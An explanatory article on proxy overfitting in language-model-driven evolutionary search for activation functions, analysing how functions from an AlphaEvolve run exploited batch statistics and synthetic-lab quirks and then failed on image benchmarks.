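# Proxy overfitting in LLM-driven evolutionary search: how discovered functions exploit batch statistics and dataset artefacts

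## How a language model and a score search for programs

Evolutionary search driven by a language model finds computer programs by trial and selection. A large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text and code, writes variants of an existing program. Separate code runs and scores each variant, and the LLM then writes new variants from those that scored better. Researchers have used the method to find mathematical constructions, rules for scheduling jobs in data centres, and parts of neural networks. A *candidate* is any program or function that the LLM proposes and the search scores.

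The score is usually a quick substitute for a measurement that would take too long to repeat thousands of times, and a candidate can score highly because of some peculiarity of the substitute. *Proxy overfitting* is a rise in the score that comes from such peculiarities and does not carry over to other data or tasks. *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a search for activation functions, a small component of neural networks. The paper reports that the search produced elaborate functions that exploited statistics of the batch of examples the network was processing. These functions scored very well in the search but did badly on ordinary image datasets.

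### The loop

That search used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). It extends the company's earlier FunSearch, which found new constructions in combinatorics (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). FunSearch evolved a single Python function of ten or twenty lines, while AlphaEvolve can work on whole files in any programming language.

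*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that a user of AlphaEvolve supplies: a description of the problem in ordinary language, an initial program, and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The initial program can be very crude. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, so a candidate program can raise its score only through what its own code does when the evaluator runs it.

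1. A database of earlier programs supplies one parent program and a few others as inspiration. High scorers have a better chance of coming up.
2. The system assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions. In one illustration from Novikov and colleagues, the prompt shows an old image classifier with an average score of 0.513 and the current one with 0.624, and asks for an idea that would improve the current one.
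3. The language model replies with an edit: a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place. For short programs it can rewrite the whole thing.
4. The system applies the edit to the parent, which yields a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and returns its scores.
6. The child enters the database with its scores attached, and the loop starts again.

FunSearch keeps the language model frozen, so whatever a run accumulates is stored in the database and returns to the model through prompts. The choice of which programs to show again is therefore quite important. Both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve avoid showing only the current best, because a population of near-copies tends to get stuck. FunSearch splits its programs into "islands" that evolve independently. Every four hours it empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each of them from a top program on a surviving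 one. AlphaEvolve uses a related scheme.

FunSearch sampled its language model on the order of a million times. AlphaEvolve, with stronger models, can manage with thousands of samples, though Bäuerle and colleagues describe runs that last several days and produce many tens of thousands of programs. People read only a small fraction of these programs, so for most candidates the score is the only evaluation.

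### Why the score is a proxy

The *target* is the performance that the searcher wants. The *fitness proxy* is the quick, automatically computed score by which the search selects candidates. In some mathematical problems the two nearly coincide. For example, if the aim is a large graph with a certain property, the evaluator can check the property and return the size of the graph. Even in mathematics, though, the evaluator may only approximate the target. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It reports that an evaluator may check only a discrete version of a condition such as "this function is positive everywhere", and that the search exploited the difference.

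The gap between the score and the real goal is wider in engineering problems. Google wanted a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, one that would strand less memory and processing power across its data centres. Novikov and colleagues could not test every candidate rule on live data centres, so they scored candidates in a simulator fed with historical snapshots of the workload. They then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, before Google deployed it. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator, and the rule recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. A proxy can therefore be a good guide, but the searcher cannot tell from the score alone whether it has been.

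Searches for parts of neural networks use a proxy because training a network takes a lot of compute. A layer of a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and adds up the results. An *activation function* then transforms each sum nonlinearly. Without this nonlinearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear operation. The most familiar activation function, ReLU, is max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. To score an activation function, an evaluator has to put it into a network, train the network, and measure how well the network performs.

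That takes a lot of computation even on a modest scale. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) trained a small image-recognition network for 10,000 steps for every function they considered. They warned that using a small network could skew the search towards functions that work only in small networks. When they tested eight of their best functions in three larger networks, they judged that six still performed well. One of the other two, x · (arcsinh x)², reached 85.1% accuracy in a network where ReLU reached 93.8%.

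AlphaEvolve needs relatively few candidates, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours scoring each one, which comes to a million compute-hours for ten thousand candidates. Vitvitskyi and colleagues use far less compute per candidate. Their evaluator trains a network with three internal layers of 64 units for just 50 steps of 128 examples each, so the network sees at most 6,400 examples before it is tested. By comparison, ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs on which they later tried their best candidates, has about 1.27 million training images. They call this setup a "small-scale lab". The *lab dataset* is the small synthetic dataset on which the evaluator trains and scores candidates.

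Besides requiring more compute, they argue, a search run directly on one massive dataset may overfit to that dataset. This seems right, because even a massive dataset is only a proxy. Whatever the proxy's size, the searcher needs *transfer*, meaning that a candidate keeps the advantage it showed on the proxy when someone uses it on data or tasks that the search never scored.

### From a fixed menu to any Python function

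The search by Ramachandran and colleagues built functions by chaining together operations from two lists. One list had about two dozen operations on one number, such as x², sin x or |x|, and the other had ten that combine two numbers, such as adding them or taking the larger. The best function it found, Swish, is x · sigmoid(βx), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant or a trainable number. According to the survey *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Swish was the first activation function to come out of an automated search. The larger versions of the search allowed something like 10¹² combinations, but each one took a single number and returned a single number.

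Genetic programming, an older approach that evolves programs through random variation and selection, had a similar limit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that its users must define in advance which mutations the system may make, and that designing a good set takes expertise in the problem. A language model removes that requirement because it has been trained on a great deal of human code and can propose any edit a programmer might write. Vitvitskyi and colleagues could therefore define their search space as any Python function that takes a tensor and returns one of the same size, subject to a cap on the amount of arithmetic.

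The tensor in that definition is an array of numbers. Networks use tensors because they process many examples at once, and a group of examples processed together is a *batch*. Inside a network, each example is a list of numbers called its *features*. Stacking these lists gives a table with one row per example and one column per feature. The *batch axis* runs from example to example, and the *feature axis* runs from feature to feature. In the lab of Vitvitskyi and colleagues, an activation function would receive 128 rows of 64 numbers at every training step. A toy batch of three examples with two features each is enough to show what a function can do with such a table.

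| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Example A | 1 | 3 |
| Example B | 2 | −4 |
| Example C | 6 | 4 |

ReLU acts on each entry separately, turning the −4 into 0 and leaving the rest unchanged. A function that works this way is called *pointwise*.

An operation across features can subtract the mean of each row from every number in that row. Example A, (1, 3), has mean 2, so it becomes (−1, 1). This function is not pointwise, because the result for the 1 depends on the 3 beside it, but it still processes each example independently of the others.

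An operation across examples subtracts the column mean instead. The column means are 3 and 1, so A becomes (−2, 2). If a different example C, with the numbers 1 and −3, shares the batch with A instead, the column means become 1 and 0, and A becomes (0, 3), even though A's own numbers have not changed. Under ReLU or the row operation, the swap would not have affected A's result. A column mean is a *batch statistic*, a quantity computed across the examples in a batch. A function is *batch-dependent* if its output for one example changes when the other examples change.

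These cases differ very little in code. The usual library function for a mean takes an optional axis argument. It averages across the features of each example if the argument is set to the last axis, and across the entire table, including other examples, if the argument is omitted. The functions that Vitvitskyi and colleagues print cover the whole range. GELUSine adds a small sine wave to a standard activation function and is pointwise. A function labelled Fourier-Informed Spectral Gating in its code comments analyses each example along the feature axis. The "Turbulent" function computes a mean and a standard deviation with no axis given, so its output for any example depends on the entire batch.

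A search using the older menu of operations could not have found the Turbulent function, because none of those operations could use neighbouring numbers. The design imposed this restriction automatically. Someone who thinks of an activation function as a curve that maps one number to another may well give the search a whole tensor, because that is how the software passes data. Every candidate can then use the other examples in the batch, whether or not anyone intended it.

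Some of the available functions are more likely to turn up than others. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row without any scoring. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that the chain had already visited. A classical random mutation operator showed no comparable convergence. The study used a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid, so the figures may not carry over to Python. Still, the results suggest that a language model keeps to familiar forms when programs are not scored, and that the score largely drives the search towards unusual ones. Consistent with this, Novikov and colleagues got clearly worse results on both problems they tried when they switched evolution off and kept giving the model the same initial program.

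### Two levels of fitting

Machine learning researchers normally separate *training data*, the examples from which a network learns, from *test data*, which they hold back to check how well it handles new cases. Often both come from the same source. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) test data come from a different range or source than the training data, which makes the test harder. Vitvitskyi and colleagues created OOD tests by splitting the range of inputs. They trained a network on inputs between 0 and 0.5 and tested it on inputs between 0.5 and 1, or trained it on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. The correct outputs come from known formulas, including random polynomials and equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. To do well, the network has to extend the formula beyond its training range.

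The fitness proxy in their search is the error on these OOD test points, with the sign flipped so that higher is better. This is a strong safeguard against overfitting the weights, but the search fits the code to the test data. Training holds a candidate's code c fixed and adjusts the weights w of the network that contains it to reduce the error on the training data, ending at some weights w(c). The search compares many versions of c and favours those for which the network with weights w(c) has the lowest error on the *test* data.

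GELUSine contains a constant set by the upper level. Its formula is GELU(x) + 0.1 · sin x, where GELU is a standard smooth relative of ReLU. The 0.1 is part of the code, so training never adjusts it. A language model wrote it, and the search kept it because the candidate containing it scored well. When Vitvitskyi and colleagues tried random values in its place, the 0.1 beat most of them on the lab datasets. In this way, a constant, a choice of formula or the decision to compute a batch statistic can encode something about the test data, even though no weight was ever trained on that data.

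The test data therefore influence the search, even though the weights are not trained on them. One score reveals little about the data, but a run collects thousands of scores and builds each new candidate from the earlier ones that scored best. The label "out-of-distribution" describes only how the test data relate to the training data. The code itself was selected on the interval from 0.5 to 1, because every ancestor of a surviving candidate had to do well there. Data that guide a choice between models are usually called *validation data*, and Vitvitskyi and colleagues use that term in one passage, though they mostly write "test".

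Measuring transfer requires data that was used in neither training nor selection. When Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up matrix multiplication on Google's chips, they collected the matrix shapes that users needed, optimised on half of them, and kept the other half to test whether the resulting rule applied more generally. To test the activation functions, Vitvitskyi and colleagues trained new networks on each of four established benchmarks, two made of images, one of molecules and one of classical algorithms.

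## The AlphaEvolve search for activation functions

Vitvitskyi and colleagues reported several AlphaEvolve runs in a preprint posted on 5 February 2026. Each run started from ReLU and scored every candidate on a single synthetic dataset. Two of the resulting functions, GELUSine and GELU-Sinc-Perturbation, roughly matched or beat the standard functions on new tasks. Other functions had errors on the synthetic data up to forty times lower than GELU's, but some of these performed very poorly at image classification.

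### What the runs selected for

The lab had five synthetic datasets. One contained 100 equations from Feynman's lectures. Two contained 100 random polynomials each. The polynomials in the first had one variable, a degree of at most nine and coefficients between 0 and 1, while those in the second had up to twenty variables. Another dataset used spherical harmonics, which extend sine and cosine waves to the surface of a sphere. The last contained products of three sine waves, sin(θ·x) · sin(φ·x) · sin(ψ·x), where the researchers drew θ, φ and ψ at random for each function and kept them fixed during training.

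Vitvitskyi and colleagues chose these formulas to test different kinds of extrapolation. The polynomials test whether a network can continue a curve beyond its training range, and the waves test whether it can learn a repeating structure. The physics equations test more general competence.

The evaluator trained the lab's small network with each candidate function at a learning rate of 0.001, then measured the mean squared error on the OOD test points. The cap on arithmetic kept training compute close to that of ReLU, but it did not limit code length, memory use, or which entries of the tensor a function could read. The lack of a memory limit caused problems later.

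The researchers also adjusted AlphaEvolve's standing instructions to the language model, telling it to act as a senior machine learning researcher specialising in robustness and OOD generalisation and to "iteratively improve the OOD Evaluation Metric". The model had to explain why each proposed function would mathematically support OOD generalisation better than the baseline. In the prompt, the researchers did not ask for short or pointwise functions or mention any use of the functions beyond the metric.

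Earlier work had mostly aimed at ordinary accuracy, but Vitvitskyi and colleagues deliberately selected on OOD error. They reasoned that a function that helps a tiny network extrapolate a formula may reflect something general about structure in data, and so may help larger networks on quite different tasks. At about the same time, Nadimpalli and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving RL*, also combined evolutionary search with code-writing language models to find activation functions. They selected for stability and performance in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, and did not explicitly study OOD generalisation.

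### The course of a run

Vitvitskyi and colleagues diagram what they call a typical run, in which AlphaEvolve first rediscovered Swish, the function that Ramachandran and colleagues found in 2017. Other runs often rediscovered GELU. In the diagrammed run, AlphaEvolve then found new ways to combine polynomials, square roots and leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that gives negative inputs a small slope instead of setting them to zero. According to the researchers, functions from this stage best balance lab score and transfer.

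Soon afterwards, the candidates stopped being pointwise and began to compute statistics along the batch axis. They quickly became very elaborate, using several *moments* of the batch. The first moment of a set of numbers is its mean, the second describes its spread, and higher moments describe features such as lopsidedness. The researchers judged that the functions from this stage heavily overfit the lab dataset.

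The lab score kept improving throughout, so it could not be used to find the best balance. Vitvitskyi and colleagues recommend looking for this "sweet spot", or else restricting the search so that it relies less on correlations in the batch, but they do not give a rule for when to stop. Their benchmark results cover nine functions collected from several runs, not the successive functions in the diagram, so readers can check the general pattern but cannot locate the sweet spot within any one run.

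### GELUSine and GELU-Sinc-Perturbation

Two of those nine functions are small modifications of GELU. *Tangma* (2025), a paper proposing another activation function, gives GELU's definition as

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. For large positive x the result is almost x, and for large negative x it is almost zero, so the curve looks like ReLU with its corner rounded off. GELUSine adds 0.1 · sin x to this curve.

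GELU-Sinc-Perturbation, or GELU-Sinc for short, multiplies GELU by a factor that ripples around 1:

GELU-Sinc(x) = GELU(x) · (1 + 0.5 · sinc x), where sinc x = sin(πx)/(πx) and sinc 0 = 1.

At x = 0 the factor is 1.5, so GELU-Sinc has a slope of 0.75 there, compared with 0.5 for GELU. At every other whole number the factor is exactly 1 and the two functions are equal. At x = 1.5 it is about 0.89. The ripples in sinc shrink as x grows, but GELU grows in proportion to x, so the ripples in their product stay about the same height. For large positive x, GELU-Sinc is therefore close to x + sin(πx)/(2π), whose wave has an amplitude of about 0.16. GELUSine approaches x + 0.1 · sin x. Although one formula is a product and the other a sum, the two functions have much the same shape on the positive side, though their wavelengths differ.

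Vitvitskyi and colleagues suggest that the wave might let a network store information about its training range and retrieve it outside that range, because a sine repeats. They found that inputs to the activation functions in trained lab networks ranged from about −2 to 2, which they consider wide enough for the extra structure to matter. This explanation is plausible for GELU-Sinc, whose wave repeats every 2 units and so completes two cycles in that interval. It fits GELUSine less well, whose wave repeats every 2π (about 6.3) units and so completes less than two-thirds of a cycle. GELUSine's advantage in the lab may have a more ordinary cause, such as its slightly steeper slope near zero.

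Both functions improved on GELU in the lab. The researchers report a mean squared error on OOD test points, averaged over the lab datasets, of 93.1 thousandths for ReLU, 78.8 for GELU, 68.7 for GELU-Sinc and 54.7 for GELUSine. Turbulent, which uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, had an error of 29.8.

The training errors were much closer together, between 1.4 and 4.1 for all of these functions. Turbulent and ReLU both had a training error of 3.5, so Turbulent's advantage in the lab came from extrapolating better.

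GELUSine came from a search run on products of sine waves. The comparison used four other datasets (the Feynman equations, two sets of polynomials and the spherical harmonics), and GELUSine had a lower error than GELU on all of them. GELU-Sinc came from a run on polynomials. It had a lower error than GELU on the polynomials and the Feynman equations but a higher error on the spherical harmonics (0.020 against 0.008).

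### Results outside the lab

The four benchmarks have little in common with the lab or with each other:

- **CIFAR-10** consists of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The researchers used a VGG network, an older design for image recognition.
- **ImageNet** has 1,000 classes of photographs. They used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network.
- **CLRS-30** tests whether a network can imitate the steps of classical algorithms. They trained on eight algorithms, including quicksort and binary search, with inputs of up to 16 items, and tested on inputs of 64 items.
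- **ogbg-molhiv** asks whether a molecule inhibits the replication of HIV. Its 41,127 molecules are split by chemical scaffold, so the test molecules have structures that the network has not seen. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), for which guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

CLRS-30 and ogbg-molhiv therefore test performance under a shift between training and test data, while the two image benchmarks typically do not. The table sorts the functions by lab error, which for the first four rows is the average of the four errors that Vitvitskyi and colleagues list separately. FISG stands for Fourier-Informed Spectral Gating and GMTU for Gaussian-Modulated Tangent Unit.

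| Function | Lab error (thousandths) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy | CLRS-30 score | ogbg-molhiv AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric Phase-Flipped | 2.0 | 22.9% | 0.1% | 0.878 | 0.657 |
| FISG | 3.3 | 34.5% | 16.7% | 0.894 | 0.655 |
| Quaternion-Inspired | 5.0 | 51.4% | out of memory | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Phase-Locked Entropic Repulsion | 7.3 | out of memory | out of memory | 0.891 | out of memory |
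| Turbulent | 29.8 | 88.6% | 61.0% | 0.833 | 0.755 |
| GMTU | 51.9 | 91.5% | 67.6% | 0.861 | 0.784 |
| GELUSine | 54.7 | 94.6% | 74.5% | 0.867 | 0.765 |
| GELU-Sinc | 68.7 | 94.8% | 73.9% | 0.887 | 0.776 |
| GELU | 78.8 | 94.8% | 74.5% | 0.874 | 0.758 |
| ReLU | 93.1 | 94.7% | 73.5% | 0.862 | 0.756 |

The lab ranking is nearly reversed on photographs. CIFAR-10 accuracy rises steadily as lab error increases, and levels off only among the last few functions in the table. Symmetric Phase-Flipped, which has the best lab score, classifies 0.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

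Vitvitskyi and colleagues consider GELU-Sinc the best function overall, although it came eighth of the nine in the lab. Compared with ReLU, it gains 0.025 on CLRS-30 and 0.020 on ogbg-molhiv, and it is very slightly ahead on both image benchmarks. It ties with GELU on CIFAR-10 and is 0.6 percentage points behind it on ImageNet, so the case for GELU-Sinc depends on its CLRS-30 and ogbg-molhiv results.

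These margins are small, and the researchers report a single figure for each function on each benchmark, with no repeated runs or error bars. Even if training were repeatable, testing on 50,000 photographs would leave a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points on each ImageNet accuracy. Retraining from different random starting weights adds further variation. *Evolution of Activation Functions* (Nader and Azar, 2021), which describes an earlier search of this kind, reported means and standard deviations over 30 runs. Without something similar, GELU-Sinc's 0.4-point lead over ReLU on ImageNet could easily be noise. The researchers also picked GELU-Sinc as the best of nine functions using results from these same benchmarks, which tends to exaggerate the winner's advantage.

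Turbulent scores 12.5 points below ReLU on ImageNet, and FISG scores almost 57 points below it. These gaps are much too large to be noise. The evidence that a function with a high lab score can transfer poorly is therefore much stronger than the evidence that GELU-Sinc improves on GELU.

On CLRS-30, however, all four functions at the top of the table beat ReLU. FISG has the highest score of any function, 0.894, and Phase-Locked and Quaternion-Inspired also finish just ahead of GELU-Sinc. Turbulent comes last, with 0.833. Someone who wanted networks that imitate algorithms on longer inputs could therefore have used the lab score to find some reasonable choices. Vitvitskyi and colleagues take these gains as a sign that the functions gave up general applicability for better performance under distribution shift. But the gains did not extend to distribution shifts in general. On ogbg-molhiv, which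 also involves a distribution shift, the three of these functions that were tested scored between 0.655 and 0.699, well below ReLU's 0.756.

The lab results also show that the failing functions were not fitted just to the formulas used in their search, even though each run scored its candidates on a single dataset. Symmetric Phase-Flipped came from a run on polynomials, but its error was at most 4 thousandths on all four lab datasets, while GELU's was 56 on the Feynman equations. FISG came from a run on the Feynman equations, and its error was at most 8 thousandths on all four.

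So these functions transferred from one synthetic dataset to another and failed only outside the lab. The researchers had chosen the nine for their performance across the whole collection, which would have removed functions that worked on only one dataset. Even so, the nine must have exploited something that the lab datasets share. Candidates include the tiny network, the 50 training steps, the narrow range of inputs and the use of regression throughout. Testing on another synthetic dataset in the same lab would not have revealed the problem.

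### What the printed code computes

Vitvitskyi and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to batch statistics. They group Quaternion-Inspired, FISG, Phase-Locked and Symmetric Phase-Flipped as functions that tend to use batch statistics explicitly, and report that all functions exploiting the batch axis do badly on images, though some help on CLRS-30. The code in their appendix does not match this grouping, because Turbulent is the only printed function that computes anything across examples.

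| Function | What one output number depends on in the printed code | The paper's own label |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent | the whole batch | tensor |
| FISG | all features of the same example | tensor |
| Symmetric Phase-Flipped | the same number and its two neighbours in the same example | tensor |
| Quaternion-Inspired | the same number only | scalar |
| Phase-Locked | the same number only | scalar |
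| GMTU, GELUSine, GELU-Sinc | the same number only | scalar |

The labels in the last column come from an appendix list that also names the dataset behind each function. They match the code but contradict the main text. A figure caption also includes Turbulent among four pointwise functions, while the text correctly describes it as the exception.

FISG treats the features of one example as if they were a short sound recording. It splits them into frequencies along the feature axis and works out what share of the total magnitude lies above the lowest quarter of the frequencies. From this share s it computes a weight g = exp(−2s), which lies between about 0.14 and 1. It also makes a second version of the example in which the phases of the high frequencies are reversed. The output mixes the original x with this altered version L(x):

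FISG(x) = g · x + (1 − g) · L(x).

The formula suggests a simpler reason for FISG's failure on images. Reversing the phases in this way is a linear operation, so L is linear, and the only nonlinear step is the choice of a single weight g for each list of features. If g varies little between lists, a stack of layers comes close to a single linear operation, which activation functions are meant to prevent. The VGG network added little nonlinearity of its own, because the researchers had left out its max-pooling steps, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. An accuracy of 34.5% on CIFAR-10 is not very surprising for a nearly linear network. This explanation does not require FISG to use the batch, but it remains a conjecture because the researchers did not measure how much g varies.

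Symmetric Phase-Flipped shifts the feature list one place to the left and one to the right so that it can combine each feature with its neighbours. It then returns one of two oscillating curves, depending on the sign of a cosine. In a fully connected layer like those in the lab, the order of the features is arbitrary, so neighbouring features are no more related than any other pair.

With the constants in the printed code, the cosine is positive for every input between −2 and 2 and first changes sign at about 2.9. Values in the lab networks that the researchers examined ran from about −2 to 2. Those networks used ReLU, GELUSine and GELU-Sinc, and the range may have been different with Symmetric Phase-Flipped. If it was similar, the jumps between the two curves hardly ever occurred in the lab, and that part of the code had almost no effect on the score. A larger network that produced larger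 values would then trigger behaviour that the search had hardly tested.

The 50-layer network's ImageNet accuracy of 0.1% is exactly chance, so it learned essentially nothing. The function may have made the network untrainable, since a network that had learned something misleading would usually still do a little better than guessing. That problem is much less likely to appear in the lab's shallow network, which is trained only briefly.

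Quaternion-Inspired has the longest formula among the pointwise functions. It multiplies x by a factor built from sines, Gaussian bumps and Chebyshev polynomials (a family of oscillating polynomials). The factor is 1 at zero, fluctuates as inputs move away from zero, and returns to 1 for inputs far from zero. The function reaches 51.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far below Turbulent's 88.6%, even though Turbulent uses the entire batch.

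GMTU also fails on images, though less dramatically, and its formula is short:

GMTU(x) = tanh(1.5x) · exp(−0.2x²) + 0.1x.

For positive inputs, the curve rises to about 0.84 near x = 1, falls to roughly half that by x = 4, and then climbs slowly again. The function has the best result of any on ogbg-molhiv but scores about six points below ReLU on ImageNet, so a short, pointwise function can still transfer badly to photographs.

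Phase-Locked provides less evidence than its place in the table suggests. It ran out of memory on three of the four benchmarks and beat ReLU on the other, so it never produced a poor score. Vitvitskyi and colleagues attribute some of the memory problems to batch statistics, but a likelier cause in the printed version is a loop that updates five input-sized arrays ten times. Training generally has to store such intermediate results to compute the weight updates, and a cap on arithmetic does not limit the memory they use.

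The published failures include one function that depends on the other examples in the batch (Turbulent), two that mix the features of a single example (FISG and Symmetric Phase-Flipped), and two pointwise curves whose shape did not suit photographs (Quaternion-Inspired and, more mildly, GMTU). Restricting the search to pointwise functions would have excluded the first three and kept the last two. Turbulent clearly failed to transfer, but it did much better on images than FISG, Symmetric Phase-Flipped or Quaternion-Inspired, none of which depends on other examples in the batch.

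None of this refutes the account of the typical run, because the elaborate functions from the end of that run, which use several moments of the batch, may not be among the printed ones. Turbulent is the only printed function that uses batch statistics, and it uses just two and fits in a dozen lines, so it is hardly "highly elaborate". The appendix also leaves out the combinations of polynomials, leaky ReLU and square roots from the middle of the run. The researchers probably saw many more batch-dependent functions than they published, and their general warning may rest on those, but readers can check it against only one printed example.

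### Comparisons the researchers did not run

Measuring the damage done by access to the batch would require two searches with the same starting function, prompt and number of candidates, one of them limited to pointwise functions. Vitvitskyi and colleagues did not run this comparison. They expected pointwise functions to be more reusable, and the best performers outside the lab were pointwise. But the pointwise functions they tested also include Quaternion-Inspired and GMTU, and a long enough search limited to pointwise functions might have produced many more like them.

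The closest recent work to the missing control is *Stronger Normalization Free Transformers* (2026), which describes a search for a pointwise function that could replace a normalisation layer, a part of a network that rescales its internal values using their statistics. The search tested functions of different shapes in an image network on ImageNet itself. It cannot serve as the control because it had a different purpose, used a much more realistic proxy, and had no matching search in which functions could read the batch.

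The effect of complexity is just as hard to isolate. The four functions with the lowest lab errors all have long code with many constants. Three of them do not transfer to images, and the fourth mostly could not run. These failures do not establish that shorter programs are better, because the four functions presumably also came from later in their runs, so length, lab score and the amount of selection all rise together. The researchers did not try a penalty on length or report how many candidates each run scored, and these influences cannot be separated afterwards with only nine functions from several runs.

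The contrast between CLRS-30 and the image benchmarks also has a rival explanation. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (2025) compares ReLU networks with networks that learn their own activation functions. Learned functions improved generalisation on several kinds of task, including regression and algorithmic tasks, by letting the networks fit more complex solutions. Classical image datasets, including CIFAR, behaved differently because networks' usual preference for simple solutions already suits them very well. The synthetic lab of Vitvitskyi and colleagues consists entirely of regression tasks, and CLRS-30 consists of algorithmic ones. Some of their functions may therefore help on such tasks and harm performance on photographs without depending on any quirk of the synthetic data. This could explain FISG's result on CLRS-30, but it is unlikely to explain an ImageNet accuracy at chance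 level.

The researchers also used the same proxy throughout, so they could not measure how transfer depends on the distance between the proxy and the target. *Evolutionary Optimization of Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2020) reports an older search in which the two were much closer. Functions evolved on CIFAR-10 were tested in the same network on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of images with 100 classes. Of the three best evolved functions, one beat both ReLU and Swish on CIFAR-10, and two beat them on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 functions also worked well on CIFAR-100 in a different version of the network, but a search run directly on that combination found a better one, σ(x) · erf(x), where σ is the sigmoid and erf is a similar S-shaped curve. The best function for the proxy was therefore not the best one for the target, even though the two datasets are closely related.

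## How a function can use its batch, and when that is legitimate

Vitvitskyi and colleagues blame batch statistics for much of the overfitting in their search. But many standard image networks also use batch statistics, through *batch normalisation*, a component that rescales the numbers inside a network. The VGG network in which the researchers tested every function on CIFAR-10 contains it. So a function can use the other examples in its batch legitimately. Whether it does depends on what information it gets from them and whether that information will still be available when the network is put to use.

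### Batch dependence defined

Take a batch X with examples x₁, …, xₙ, and write f(X)ᵢ for the output that a function f gives for example i. The function is batch-dependent if, for some pair of different examples i and j, there are two batches X and X′ that differ only in example j, with

f(X)ᵢ ≠ f(X′)ᵢ.

One such pair of batches proves that a function is batch-dependent, but a swap that leaves the output unchanged is only weak evidence that it isn't. If a function subtracts the largest value in the batch from every value, its output for example i stays the same when other, smaller values change, unless one of them becomes the largest.

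*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (Wu and Johnson, 2021) expresses the idea through regrouping: running two batches through batch normalisation together gives a different result from running them separately and joining the outputs. This check is easy to run on real code, and it also catches a function that divides by the number of examples, which swapping examples would not reveal.

### Turbulent, worked through

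Turbulent, the one printed function that depends on the batch, has the formula

Turbulent(x) = sign(x) · log(1 + 0.5|x|) + 0.2 · exp(−z²/2) · sin(2x), where z = (x − m)/s.

Here log is the natural logarithm, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the numbers in the tensor, across both examples and features. (The code adds a millionth to s to avoid dividing by zero.) The first term is pointwise and grows slowly in both directions. The second term is a ripple whose height follows a bell curve centred on the tensor's mean. The ripple can reach 0.2 at the mean, about 0.12 one standard deviation away, and less than 0.03 two standard deviations away.

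Suppose each example has a single feature, and one example has the value 0.6. The first term is then log 1.3, or about 0.262, in any batch. The ripple is at most 0.2 · sin 1.2, or about 0.186, and its actual size depends on the rest of the batch.

| Rest of the batch | m | s | z | Share of the ripple that survives | Output for 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many values spread evenly over (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.144 | 2.42 | 5% | 0.27 |
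| Many values spread evenly over (0.5, 1) | 0.75 | 0.144 | −1.04 | 58% | 0.37 |
| Many values spread evenly over (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.289 | 0.35 | 94% | 0.44 |
| No other examples | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.45 |

The highest of these outputs is about 65% above the lowest, although the example itself never changes.

### Why the batch could help in the lab

The lab's split uses values in (0, 0.5) for training and (0.5, 1) for testing, so a large training batch has a mean near 0.25 and a large test batch has a mean near 0.75. The shift is therefore visible in the batch mean, and standardising removes it. Raising every number in a batch by the same amount raises m by that amount and leaves x − m and s unchanged. A training value of 0.1 and a test value of 0.6 both lie 1.04 standard deviations below their batch mean, so both keep 58% of their ripple.

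Suppose instead that the function had stored m and s from training. A test value of 0.6 would keep 5% of its ripple, and a value of 0.75 would keep about 0.25%. The ripple would almost disappear over most of the test range, and the later layers would receive a curve they were not trained on. When m and s are computed from the test batch, the ripple moves with the data.

The logarithm and the sine still take the original x, so the correction is only partial. This may well be an advantage, because a network that removed the shift completely could not distinguish a test batch from a training batch and would return the formula's values for the wrong range.

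In the actual lab network, where the function comes after a layer with 64 features, the batch can still reveal the shift, but mostly through its standard deviation. The weights in such a layer normally have both signs, so higher inputs push some features up and others down, and the mean of the whole tensor may hardly change. If the weights average zero and the layer adds no constants, the standard deviation of the numbers entering the first activation function grows by a factor of √7, or about 2.6, because the mean square of the inputs rises from 1/12 to 7/12 between the two ranges. Dividing by s cancels that increase in z.

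All of this follows from the formula, and no experiment has isolated it. Vitvitskyi and colleagues could have tested it by replacing m and s in a trained Turbulent network with averages stored from training and measuring the OOD error again, or by mixing training-range points into the test batches, but they report neither test. The language model's code comments add little evidence. They describe the second term as making the function "aware of the distribution of its inputs for a given batch", but the purpose they give is to keep the network from getting stuck during training.

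Turbulent's slowly growing first term could also explain some of its low lab error. The pointwise GMTU, whose curve also flattens out, beat GELU in the lab without using the batch. The batch may explain Turbulent's further lead over GMTU, but the two curves differ in other ways too.

### What breaks it

Small batches give poor estimates of m and s. The batch mean is typically off by about 9% of a standard deviation with 128 independent values, and by about 35% with eight. In the extreme case, a batch of two different single-feature examples, one always lies exactly one standard deviation above the mean and the other exactly one below. Both therefore keep 61% of their ripple whatever their values, and the statistics contain no information about the shift.

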